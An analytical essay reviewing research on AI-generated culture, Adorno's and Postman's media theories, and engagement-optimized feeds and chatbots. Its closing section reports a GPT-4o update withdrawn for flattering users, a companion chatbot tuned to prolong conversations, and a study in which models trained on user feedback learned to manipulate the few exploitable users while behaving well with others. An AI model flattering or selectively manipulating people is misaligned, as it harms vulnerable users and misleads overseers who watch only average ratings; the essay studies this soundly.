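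An image model, however, does not assemble pictures from ready-made parts. Meyer points out that the model no longer has access to its training images when it makes a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by patterns it learned in training. Standardization here must mean that the details and the plan both come from the same learned patterns, rather than that stock details are slotted into a plan.

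Meyer also describes something like the old loop between supply and demand. To select attractive training pictures, developers used a model that predicted how people would rate an image. It had learned mainly from ratings on a photography contest site and a channel on the chat platform Discord. The raters were mostly men from the US and Europe, and a handful of them had a large influence. The selected pictures helped train Midjourney and its rival Stable Diffusion. Midjourney then recorded which of its images users enlarged, shared and liked, and used this data to adjust later versions. Meyer calls the process a "recursive algorithmization of taste".

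In March 2023, Midjourney's fifth version began to show more ethnic diversity, but the next release made whiteness the norm again, apparently because customers hadn't liked the change. Meyer illustrates this with a single prompt, "family", and infers the reason, so the case is only suggestive. The company may have given in to a preference its customers already had, or to one that earlier versions had encouraged.

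Some experimental evidence suggests that variety drawn from AI can be narrower than it looks. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) reports a study in which 293 people wrote short stories with different amounts of AI help. Those who saw AI-generated ideas wrote stories that were more alike. This happened without anyone forbidding unusual stories, whereas in Adorno's account agencies shut out unusual songs.

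Exit in English's *AI and The Culture Industry* (2024) argues that AI suits the culture industry perfectly. The essay dismisses the linguist Noam Chomsky's objection that AI systems can't reason or criticize creatively, on the grounds that the industry only ever varies what already exists. The argument is persuasive only if one already accepts Adorno and Horkheimer's description of the industry.

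### No single broadcast, and cheap entry

In 1944, Adorno and Horkheimer objected that radio gave every listener the same programs. Two neighbors' feeds today may have no videos in common, but Carrasco-Campos replies that personalization serves the same function as central programming did. MIDiA Research's *The music industry's personalisation paradox* lends this some support, since it argues that as listening fragments, people become more attached to the platform than to any artist or song. But people can use the same platform without hearing works made to the same formula. Adorno and Horkheimer claimed that the works themselves were alike, so anyone who drops that claim is defending a different thesis.

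Making things has also become easier. Pram and Morreale (2025), in *Opening Musical Creativity?*, examine four AI music generators, including Suno and Udio, that require no musical training. They find that "democratizing" music is often more a marketing claim than a real principle. *Generative AI, Everyday Aesthetic Production and the Imperial Mode of Living* (2025) similarly criticizes how companies sell limitless, effortless making. Pilati and Tartari (2025), in *Copy, Paste, Create*, are more hopeful and see generative AI as a new form of participatory and decentralized creativity.

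Cheap entry is a bigger problem for the account of film, which relied on the high cost of reaching an audience, than for the account of songs. Writing a song was already cheap in 1941, and Adorno located the industry's power in promotion. That power may have survived, because anyone can now make a song but getting people to hear it is still difficult. *If you don't have a strong social media game* (2026), a study of independent music producers in Liverpool, argues that streaming services and social media platforms organize the conditions in which these producers work.

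*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) challenges the claim that supply creates demand. It argues that "slop", the dismissive name for cheap, mass-produced AI content, meets an existing need because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. Adorno and Horkheimer would answer that the industry taught people to want endless content. Settling the disagreement would require evidence about what people wanted before the content arrived.

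Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, describes people who generate endless variations of ambient music and use bots to stream it, collecting small payments from platforms such as Spotify. He cites an estimate that up to 10 percent of all streams in 2021 might have been artificial. He distinguishes this practice from pseudo-individualization because it disconnects people from culture without giving them an illusion of choice. The money still comes from human subscribers and from advertisers who want to reach people, so the scheme depends on a real audience.

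### What would count against the thesis

The thesis is hard to disprove because its defenders can count both films that follow the formula and films that break it as support. When Orson Welles broke the rules, Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the industry forgave him because his departures only strengthened the system. Carrasco-Campos similarly treats deliberately ugly or absurd internet styles as rebellion that platforms have already absorbed. To be testable, the thesis needs some way to tell real differences from fake ones.

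Adorno's comparison with Beethoven suggests a way to test his claim that the parts of popular songs are interchangeable. Researchers could take hit songs, replace the opening of each chorus with one from another hit in a matching key and tempo, and ask people who don't know the songs which versions sound coherent. It would support Adorno if listeners couldn't tell, but if they regularly noticed the substitutions, the parts would be less interchangeable than he claimed. The same experiment would work on AI-generated songs. Vinícius Jonas de Aguiar likewise argues, in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, that we can fairly assess what AI means for music only by judging the finished pieces aesthetically.

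Adorno's explanation for the sameness can also be tested. If songs are alike because powerful agencies exclude the rest, they should be more varied where nobody can exclude them. People who make songs with a generator for their own enjoyment don't need an agency's approval. If their songs are just as formulaic, the likelier cause is imitation, since a model trained on hits learns the rules without anyone enforcing them. Adorno described imitation as the stage before monopoly. In this case, it could sustain standardization without the concentrated power he blamed.

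Sales figures alone cannot establish a feedback loop between supply and demand. Suppose a studio releases nine romances and one tragedy, and people choose among them at random. Romances will sell about 90 percent of the tickets, and the studio may conclude that the public loves romance, even though each film sold equally well. For the loop to exist, seeing romances must make people want more of them. Researchers could test this by showing different people different mixes of films and measuring what they choose afterward. If their tastes hardly changed, that would count against the thesis.

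Adorno admitted that research had not conclusively proved particular products harmful, but he thought their effects built up over time, as "steady drops hollow the stone". He also conceded that the industry made large bad investments, which he linked to new techniques that made whole branches obsolete. This concession matters because companies that could manufacture demand would seldom need to write off what they had made.

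### Monopoly then and now

Adorno and Horkheimer called the studios and broadcasters "weak and dependent" compared with the steel, oil, electricity and chemical industries, whose leaders they had to appease. This no longer describes the largest platforms. Google, which is far richer than any steel company, owns YouTube, sells the advertising on it and develops its own generative models. Adorno and Horkheimer's thesis still holds and may even be stronger now, because the people who hold economic power are more closely tied to the people who run culture. *Music, Art, Machine Learning, and Standardization*, which builds on their work, predicts that machine learning will further concentrate economic power in music and art.

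Smaller AI companies look more like the old studios. A firm that makes a music or image generator usually has to rent computing power from a larger company and raise money from investors, and it has competitors. Meyer describes how Midjourney, OpenAI and Google dealt differently with racial bias in their images, but thinks their products share an aesthetic because they all compete for users' approval. Adorno and Horkheimer would probably compare the differences between these products to those between Chrysler and General Motors cars, which they considered illusory.

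They explained such cases by saying that the companies were economically entangled and that their executives agreed not to approve anything that broke their own rules. Image generators can be alike for a simpler reason, which is that they share training data. The collection of five billion captioned images behind Midjourney and Stable Diffusion is open source, and so is the subset chosen for beauty, so rival companies with different owners can start from the same pictures and the same few people's taste. Breaking up a dominant AI company would not change this if the new companies all kept training on the same data.

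## How a medium shapes thought, from television to language models

Neil Postman blamed a medium's effects on its form. He thought the ideas a medium makes easy to express come to fill a culture. Scholars call this approach media ecology because it treats media as environments that people live in. Postman would not have expected new owners, or new training data for a language model, to change a medium's effects very much.

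In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) gives the example of the mechanical clock. In his account, Benedictine monks wanted to pray at seven regular times a day, and clocks made that possible. By the mid-fourteenth century, clocks also regulated the hours of workmen and merchants. People who lived by the clock began to treat time as a series of equal units, without anyone having to argue for a new theory of time.

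In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Postman claims only that a major new medium changes public discourse, because it encourages some uses of the mind over others and changes what people count as intelligence. For example, someone who knows thousands of proverbs seems wise in a culture without writing but quaint in a culture of print. Postman also suspects that media change people's mental capacities, but says his argument doesn't need this.

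### From print to television

In October 1854, Stephen Douglas gave a three-hour speech in Peoria, Illinois. Abraham Lincoln, who was due to reply, said it was five o'clock and he would need about as long. He suggested that everyone go home for dinner and come back for four more hours, and they did. Postman thinks people could follow such speeches because they were used to print. A written sentence nearly always makes a claim, and a reader alone with a page has time to check each claim against the one before. Lincoln and Douglas wrote out their speeches and planned even their rebuttals on paper, so their listeners were in effect hearing written prose.

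This picture of print is too flattering. An otherwise admiring essay in Public Discourse concedes that early American newspapers and pamphlets also carried plenty of rumor, invective and propaganda. Postman mentions the liquor and name-calling at the Lincoln-Douglas debates. He puts male literacy in seventeenth-century Massachusetts and Connecticut at 89 to 95 percent, but the evidence is mostly signatures, which don't show that a man could follow a long argument. He also compares two exceptional speakers with the televised presidential debates of 1984, which allowed five minutes for an answer and one for a rebuttal. Some of the difference between the debates is surely due to the speakers and the rules.

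He dates the decline from the telegraph. Until the 1840s, news traveled no faster than a train, about 35 miles an hour, and most of it concerned things readers could act on. The telegraph let newspapers fill their pages with distant fires and crimes that readers could do nothing about. Postman calls this a change in the "information-action ratio". Photographs made the problem worse. A photograph can show a particular tree but can't express a general idea about nature, and nobody can refute it. A headline with a picture gave people the feeling of knowing something. He even suggests that crossword puzzles became popular around then because people needed a use for their disconnected facts.

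But Postman's own chronology complicates his argument. Penny newspapers were selling stories about crime and sex in the 1830s, before the telegraph, and he grants that they had already begun to treat irrelevant information as news. If print, the medium that trained Lincoln's audience, could also produce this, then the way publishers made their money explains part of what he blames on electricity.

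Television combined the telegraph's speed with the photograph's images and brought both into the home. The average shot on network television lasted 3.5 seconds. Postman objected that television had made entertainment "the natural format for the representation of all experience", so that viewers came to expect it from teachers, preachers and presidents too. He didn't mind that television itself was entertaining.

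Postman's best evidence is a program that tried to be serious, an 80-minute discussion that ABC broadcast without music or commercials in November 1983, after showing *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. The six guests, who included Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and the writer Elie Wiesel, each had about five minutes to speak and mostly ignored one another's points. Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary, said he had at least fifteen proposals for reducing nuclear arms, but nobody discussed them. Postman thinks the guests performed because a person who stops to think looks dull on screen. However, six guests taking turns might have had the same trouble on the radio.

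He also cites experiments on memory, which are weaker than they sound. In one, only 3.5 percent of viewers correctly answered all twelve true-or-false questions about two 30-second clips. But if the questions were independent, even people with a 76 percent chance of getting each one right would answer all twelve correctly only about 3.7 percent of the time (0.76¹² ≈ 0.037). In another study, 51 percent of viewers couldn't recall a single item minutes after a news program, but that figure means little without a comparison group of readers. A third study gave students the same news on television, on the radio or in print, and the readers remembered names and numbers better. That is real evidence that form matters, though it doesn't show that readers also follow arguments better.

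Postman took his fear from Huxley's *Brave New World*, where nobody wants to read books and the truth is lost among irrelevant information, rather than from George Orwell's *1984*, where the state bans books and hides the truth. He thought Americans were well prepared to resist tyranny but had no idea how to resist amusement, since there was no oppressor to fight. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a loss of control that requires no malicious actor. Unlike the people in their account, Huxley's citizens remain the audience, and everything around them exists to please them.

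### Determinism and profit

Critics call the view that a medium's form alone determines its effects technological determinism, and object that it leaves little role for laws, owners and audiences. Postman partly answers them by distinguishing a technology, which is a machine, from a medium, which is the social environment that grows up around its use. He says television in a country with one government channel and no commercials is a different medium from American television, even though the sets are the same.

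In *Technopoly*, though, Postman writes that the uses of a technology mostly follow from its structure, and that once a culture admits it, "it plays out its hand". The two positions are hard to reconcile. If public funding or a small number of sets can keep television from turning into show business, then American advertising must explain some of the character of American television. A more modest claim still stands. A medium's form makes some uses easier than others, and institutions and habits then affect which uses become common.

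Postman (1998) summed up his thinking in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, a talk in Denver. He argued that every technology has disadvantages as well as benefits, and that some people gain from it while others lose. Each technology has a built-in bias, so that to a person with a computer, everything looks like data. A new technology changes the whole culture, as a drop of red dye colors a whole beaker of water. Finally, people come to see technologies as part of nature. When Postman asked his students when the alphabet was invented, they were as astonished as if he had asked when clouds were invented.

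In *The postman always rings twice*, the critic Rob Horning finds these five ideas hard to dispute but thinks Postman's work as a whole stops short of criticizing capitalism. Horning argues that by describing history as a clash between ways of knowing, Postman obscures the fight over money and power and leaves each person to resist alone.

This is too harsh as a claim about what Postman noticed. In the Denver talk, he tells his listeners to ask whose interests a technology serves, and says that capitalists "need to be carefully watched and disciplined". He adds that the executives who ruined political debate had only wanted to turn television into a money machine. But he never uses the profit motive to explain why American television took the form it did. His main remedy in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* is for people to understand their media better, which wouldn't give them any say over what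 a company builds. Horning is right about that gap, and it matters more for chatbots, because companies can change how their chatbots behave from one month to the next.

### A chatbot, feature by feature

Postman died in 2003, so any account of what he would have thought of chatbots is a reconstruction. His method was to ask what a medium makes easy, what it makes difficult, and what it leads people to expect everywhere else.

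A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer where a library or a page of search results would offer several sources that may disagree. Postman's method implies that people will come to equate knowing something with having the answer, and will get less practice at weighing one claim against another. He expected television to make discourse fragmented and incoherent. This is nearly the opposite problem, since a chatbot answers in the connected prose whose loss he regretted. The closer parallel is the legend that opens *Technopoly*, in which King Thamus warns the inventor of writing that pupils will receive "a quantity of information without proper instruction" and mistake it for wisdom. Postman thought Thamus was right about this danger but wrong to overlook the benefits of writing.

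Melumad and Yun (2025) tested something close to this prediction in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, and other people were less inclined to follow it. The effect appeared even when the underlying facts were the same, which is good evidence that the form of the information matters. But these were single short tasks, and someone who wanted to plant a garden could keep asking the chatbot questions.

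A chatbot's answer also has no visible author. Postman describes a doctoral examination in which the professors objected to a footnote citing a conversation in a hotel. They wanted a book or an article, because they assumed that an author had thought a written statement over and that editors had checked it. A chatbot's prose looks like published writing, though no one may have checked it, so his method would lead us to expect readers to trust it more than they should. He had the opposite worry about television, where speakers were so visible that viewers judged their faces instead of their arguments. A chatbot without a face removes that distraction, and he would have had to count that as an improvement.

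People may still imagine someone behind a chatbot's words. *Technopoly* discusses ELIZA, a simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. (Roughly) Daily quotes Weizenbaum's surprise that very brief contact with it could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". ELIZA mostly turned people's own statements back into questions. Since it added almost no content of its own, the conversational form must have produced most of the effect. This is one inventor's observation, not a controlled study, but it is the sort of effect Postman's theory would predict.

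On Postman's account, a chatbot's instant replies have mixed effects. He complained that the telegraph brought people information "which answered no question we had asked" and gave them no chance to respond. A chatbot answers the user's question, and the user can reply. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap can then fix it, so the ratio of information to action should improve. But Postman also counted a tolerance for delayed response among the habits that print encouraged, and he noticed that guests on television could hardly ever say "Let me think about that". He would predict that chatbots, like television, will make it harder for people to leave a question open.

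Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people, who often like being agreed with. Television flatters its viewers too, but a broadcaster has to please millions of them at once. Trousdale's *The Price of Mass Amusement* treats this as one of the main differences between television and social media, whose algorithms adapt to each person's preferences and prejudices. A chatbot can even supply new arguments for an opinion that only one user holds. Postman's method would predict that people will come to expect agreement from teachers and friends as well, just as he thought viewers had come to expect entertainment. This extends his forecast about pleasure to the pleasure of being agreed with. However, developers can train a chatbot to disagree more, so the tendency depends on how companies currently run chatbots, and Horning's question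 about who profits applies.

The last feature is that conversations with a chatbot are private. Lincoln's listeners all heard the same speech and could argue about it on the way home. Even television gave people something in common, and Trousdale writes that "at least we were in the audience together". Two people who ask a chatbot about the same election may get different answers that nobody else will read, so a mistake in one can go uncorrected. Postman thought television would make public discussion trivial, while chatbots would move part of it out of public view.

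That forecast differs from the one he made for television, but Postman had already raised a similar worry in *Technopoly*, three decades before ChatGPT. He argued that schools had kept a four-hundred-year truce between print, which people read alone, and speech, which they share. His fear, which didn't depend on computers being able to talk, was that computers in classrooms would end the truce in favor of private learning, and he asked whether they would "raise egocentrism to the status of a virtue".

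Postman's method explains less about a machine that composes the messages itself. He uses "conversation" for all the techniques that let the people of a culture exchange messages, which assumes a person at each end, but when someone talks to a chatbot, there may be nobody at the other end. He can explain how the form of the exchange affects the user. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that ideas will spread because they suit the machine, and Postman's account of television gives no reason to expect that.

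### Borrowed words and forgotten essays

Language models use certain words unusually often, and people have started to use those words more. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They compared each word's frequency with the frequency predicted from earlier years, and found a sudden jump in stylistic words such as "delves". From the size of the jump, they estimated that a language model was used on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts. This shows that scientists use language models, but not that their own language has changed, since a model may have written the sentences.

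Speech is a better test. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and conversational podcasts. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers were probably reading from scripts a chatbot had helped write, though this is less likely in a casual podcast. People could also have picked up the words from one another, or from articles, without using a chatbot.

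Neither study does much to confirm Postman's argument. A person who says "delve" instead of "explore" hasn't begun to think differently. The preference for "delve" also came from how companies trained particular models, so another model with the same chat window could prefer other words. Postman considered new vocabulary fairly harmless. He worried that technology could change the meanings of old words, such as "truth", "memory" and "wisdom", without anyone noticing. Counting words can't detect such a change, so researchers would have to ask, for example, whether students who use chatbots still think that "knowing" a subject includes being able to explain it without help.

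In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also showed the weakest connections between brain regions.

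The memory result is striking, but people naturally remember less of a text they didn't compose. Weaker connectivity may only mean that participants were working less hard at the time. The researchers looked for lasting effects by having some participants switch conditions in a fourth session, but only 18 people took part, and they were returning to topics they had already written about. The study gives little reason to think that ChatGPT damages the brain. It does suggest that a person can now produce an essay without much of the thinking that teachers used to assume an essay required. This is closer to Postman's claim, which was about what a culture accepts as a sign of intelligence.

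An experiment with programmers suggests that much depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. But people in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who let it write everything. They chose their own approach, so they may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. The quiz also tested programming, not prose. Even so, a strict determinist would have trouble explaining the spread of scores within the AI group, since everyone in it had the same assistant and task.

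## Competition for attention and optimizing for engagement

Two video apps can look identical on a phone even if one ranks videos by watch time and the other by what viewers say they valued. Postman's theory does little to explain this difference because it starts from the form of a medium. The attention critics explain it by what each company sells, which determines what the company measures.

### From scarce attention to audiences for sale

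In a passage reprinted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), Simon says that a poverty of attention creates "a need to allocate that attention efficiently". He advised organizations that a computer saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. He assumed that whoever ran such a system wanted to save people's time. A recommender that picks ten videos from millions meets this condition, yet its users may spend longer watching than they did before.

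Smythe described broadcasters as selling audiences to advertisers, who could specify age, income, credit card status and even a devotion to model trains. He also claimed that audiences work for the advertiser without pay, by learning which brands to buy. Sut Jhally and Bill Livant developed this idea in *Watching as Working* (1986), arguing that commercial media need people "to watch extra", beyond what they would have watched anyway. They quote a boy who says he doesn't want to watch television but can't help it. Graham Murdock objected that Smythe took North America as the model for everyone. According to the abstract of Murdock's *Blindspots about Western Marxism*, European media and European Marxism had developed differently. The objection limits the theory's reach, since a publicly funded broadcaster has less reason to make people watch extra.

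In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), Tim Wu added a history of how advertising spread and how people revolted against it. Each new medium let advertisers reach people at times or in places they couldn't before. For example, the radio comedy *Amos 'n' Andy* brought toothpaste advertising into the family evening. People eventually fought back with remote controls and, later, ad blockers.

In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams, who worked on advertising strategy at Google before turning to philosophy, asks what people lose when technologies compete for their attention. He compares digital technology to a GPS that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place. A distracting app can keep a woman from finishing a letter and, over months, from being the kind of friend she means to be. Williams worries most about people losing the ability to work out what their goals are, because that loss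 is hard for them to notice.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that companies collect far more data about behavior than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. In Zuboff's account, the surest way to make a prediction come true is to steer the person. Her examples include the game *Pokémon Go*, whose maker charged businesses for drawing players to their locations. What these companies sell is closer to a guarantee of behavior than the chance to address people that Smythe's broadcaster sold to advertisers.

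### From the sale to the content

Platforms could charge their users instead of selling their attention. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why most don't: people react more strongly to a price in money than to extra advertisements, targeting shows people advertisements they may want, and a platform can show more advertisements to users who mind them less. The paper studies these reasons using a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users.

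A company that sells attention has to measure it. Nielsen did this for television with samples of viewers, but a platform can record what every user does. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by such predictions holds people's attention. According to *Bonsai* (2025), when Meta tested feeds in roughly chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

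Finally, the people who make the content adapt to what gets engagement. Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favor posts that provoked comments and shares. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Politicians have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, so better evidence comes from *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), which followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those whose outraged tweets attracted more likes and shares went on to express more outrage.

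### When more use means more value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the reasonable assumption that people use what they enjoy can mislead a company, even one that cares only about its users' happiness. They imagine a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

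Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self values. After each item in a feed, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item regardless. Let *v* be the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and *W* the value of spending that time elsewhere. The expected length of a session, in items, is

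*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected net value to the user is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second term covers the overrun, when the user gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one. A user who expects *S* to be negative never opens the app.

The following numbers are an illustration, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

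| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of nine items. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart, though one is worth nine times as much to the user. In the last row, the user would lose more from the overrun than they gain from the rest of the session, so they quit. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse, much as it does when heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

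Being hard to put down isn't always bad, because the things that hook people are often enjoyable too. Suppose *q* stays at 0.8 and an item's value rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user then does best when *p* is about 0.55 and sessions last about six items. A company that maximized session length would raise *p* to about 0.9. Sessions would then last 14 or 15 items, and the user would be no better off than without the app. More use is therefore a good sign until *p* reaches about 0.55 and a bad sign after that.

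The company needs other evidence to know which side of that point it is on, and it could ask people afterward. Suppose 60 percent of the people who see post A click on it, and 40 percent of those who see post B. When asked, 20 percent of the people who clicked on A say they are glad they did, compared with 80 percent for B. Ranking by clicks puts A first. But for every 100 people who see each post, A gets 12 clicks that people are glad they made and 48 that they aren't, while B gets 32 and 8. A should rank first only if more than 53 percent of the people who clicked on it were glad they did (32/60 ≈ 0.53). Writers who can see only the clicks will also make more posts like A.

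Ranking by clicks would do no harm if every post had the same endorsement rate. The harm it does in practice depends on how much those rates vary across a real feed.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. Milli and her coauthors collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from.

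Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted from most of the feed, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

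Ranking by users' ratings risked creating echo chambers because the tweets it removed from the feed were mainly those from the other political side and those attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When Milli and her coauthors broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not fill up with tweets from the user's own side. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, while a platform has thousands.

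### Using an app and wishing it away

The users Kleinberg and colleagues describe overconsume because of weak self-control, but people can also be stuck with a product they use deliberately. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using offers of real money so that careless answers could cost them something.

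They first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students heard that others at their university would also be asked to quit, the amounts fell to $39 and $37. They then asked about shutting down the accounts of all participating students, including the respondent's own. The same users would pay an average of $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

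In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report why people who wished Instagram or TikTok did not exist kept using them. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. A survey about map apps tested whether students simply dislike phones, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without map apps.

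The TikTok result depends on the measure used. When money was involved, 60 percent of users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The sample was also selective, because only 57 percent of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Bursztyn and colleagues report that students saw only about a 45 percent chance that the mass shutdown of Instagram would go ahead, though those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

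Better ranking would not free people from this trap. A student who opens Instagram because her friends arrange their weekends there will still have to open it after the company starts ranking posts by what she endorses, because her use depends much more on her friends than on the feed. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, concludes from this and related research that many people use social media because other people do, and know they would be better off if everyone used it less.

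### Quitting, and changing the feed

If engagement-driven feeds make people miserable, people should feel better after quitting them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers paid some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and others $25 to stay off for one week. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks reported feeling better than the one-week group by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

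These effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite improved mood by 0.27 standard deviations. But people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with its competitors more than with life offline. Participants also quit while their friends stayed, so the experiment didn't measure what would happen if everyone left at once.

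In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid rude and hostile posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and their loneliness rose. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The harm was greatest for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, so the filter may have hidden their friends' arguments along with the abuse. The study is fairly small and needs repeating, but it gives some reason to doubt that everything engagement rewards is bad for the person who sees it.

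*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A less divisive feed therefore cost the platforms almost nothing, at least on desktop computers, where the experiment took place. This weakens both the claim by some critics that platforms must choose between profit and civility and the use of cost as an excuse by some platforms.

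Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes from switching to a chronological feed, limiting reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests a reason for caution about these null results. Nearly 5,000 Americans used either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's political views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. People follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and those accounts stay in their feed after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off may therefore miss much of the effect the algorithm has already had.

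Most of this evidence comes from Americans. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a planned two-week experiment in 23 countries, which may show how well the findings apply in other countries.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A feed can only choose among posts that someone has made. If one kind of post gets more clicks, the feed will get more of them only if writers notice and change what they write. With a chatbot, training directly changes the model that produces the text. Kleinberg and colleagues thought it would stretch their party metaphor to imagine a host who could engineer the chips to maximize consumption, but a company that trains a model on its users' reactions does something quite similar.

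Some companies have trained AI models to increase engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the company behind the companion app Chai trained a model to predict which replies would keep people talking, then used it to choose the chatbot's replies. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer.

General-purpose chatbots that learn from user ratings can learn to flatter, even though a rating takes more judgment than a click. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal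 that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had seemed to like it.

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A company tracking only the average rating would not notice the problem, although models may find it harder to identify which real users are easy to manipulate.

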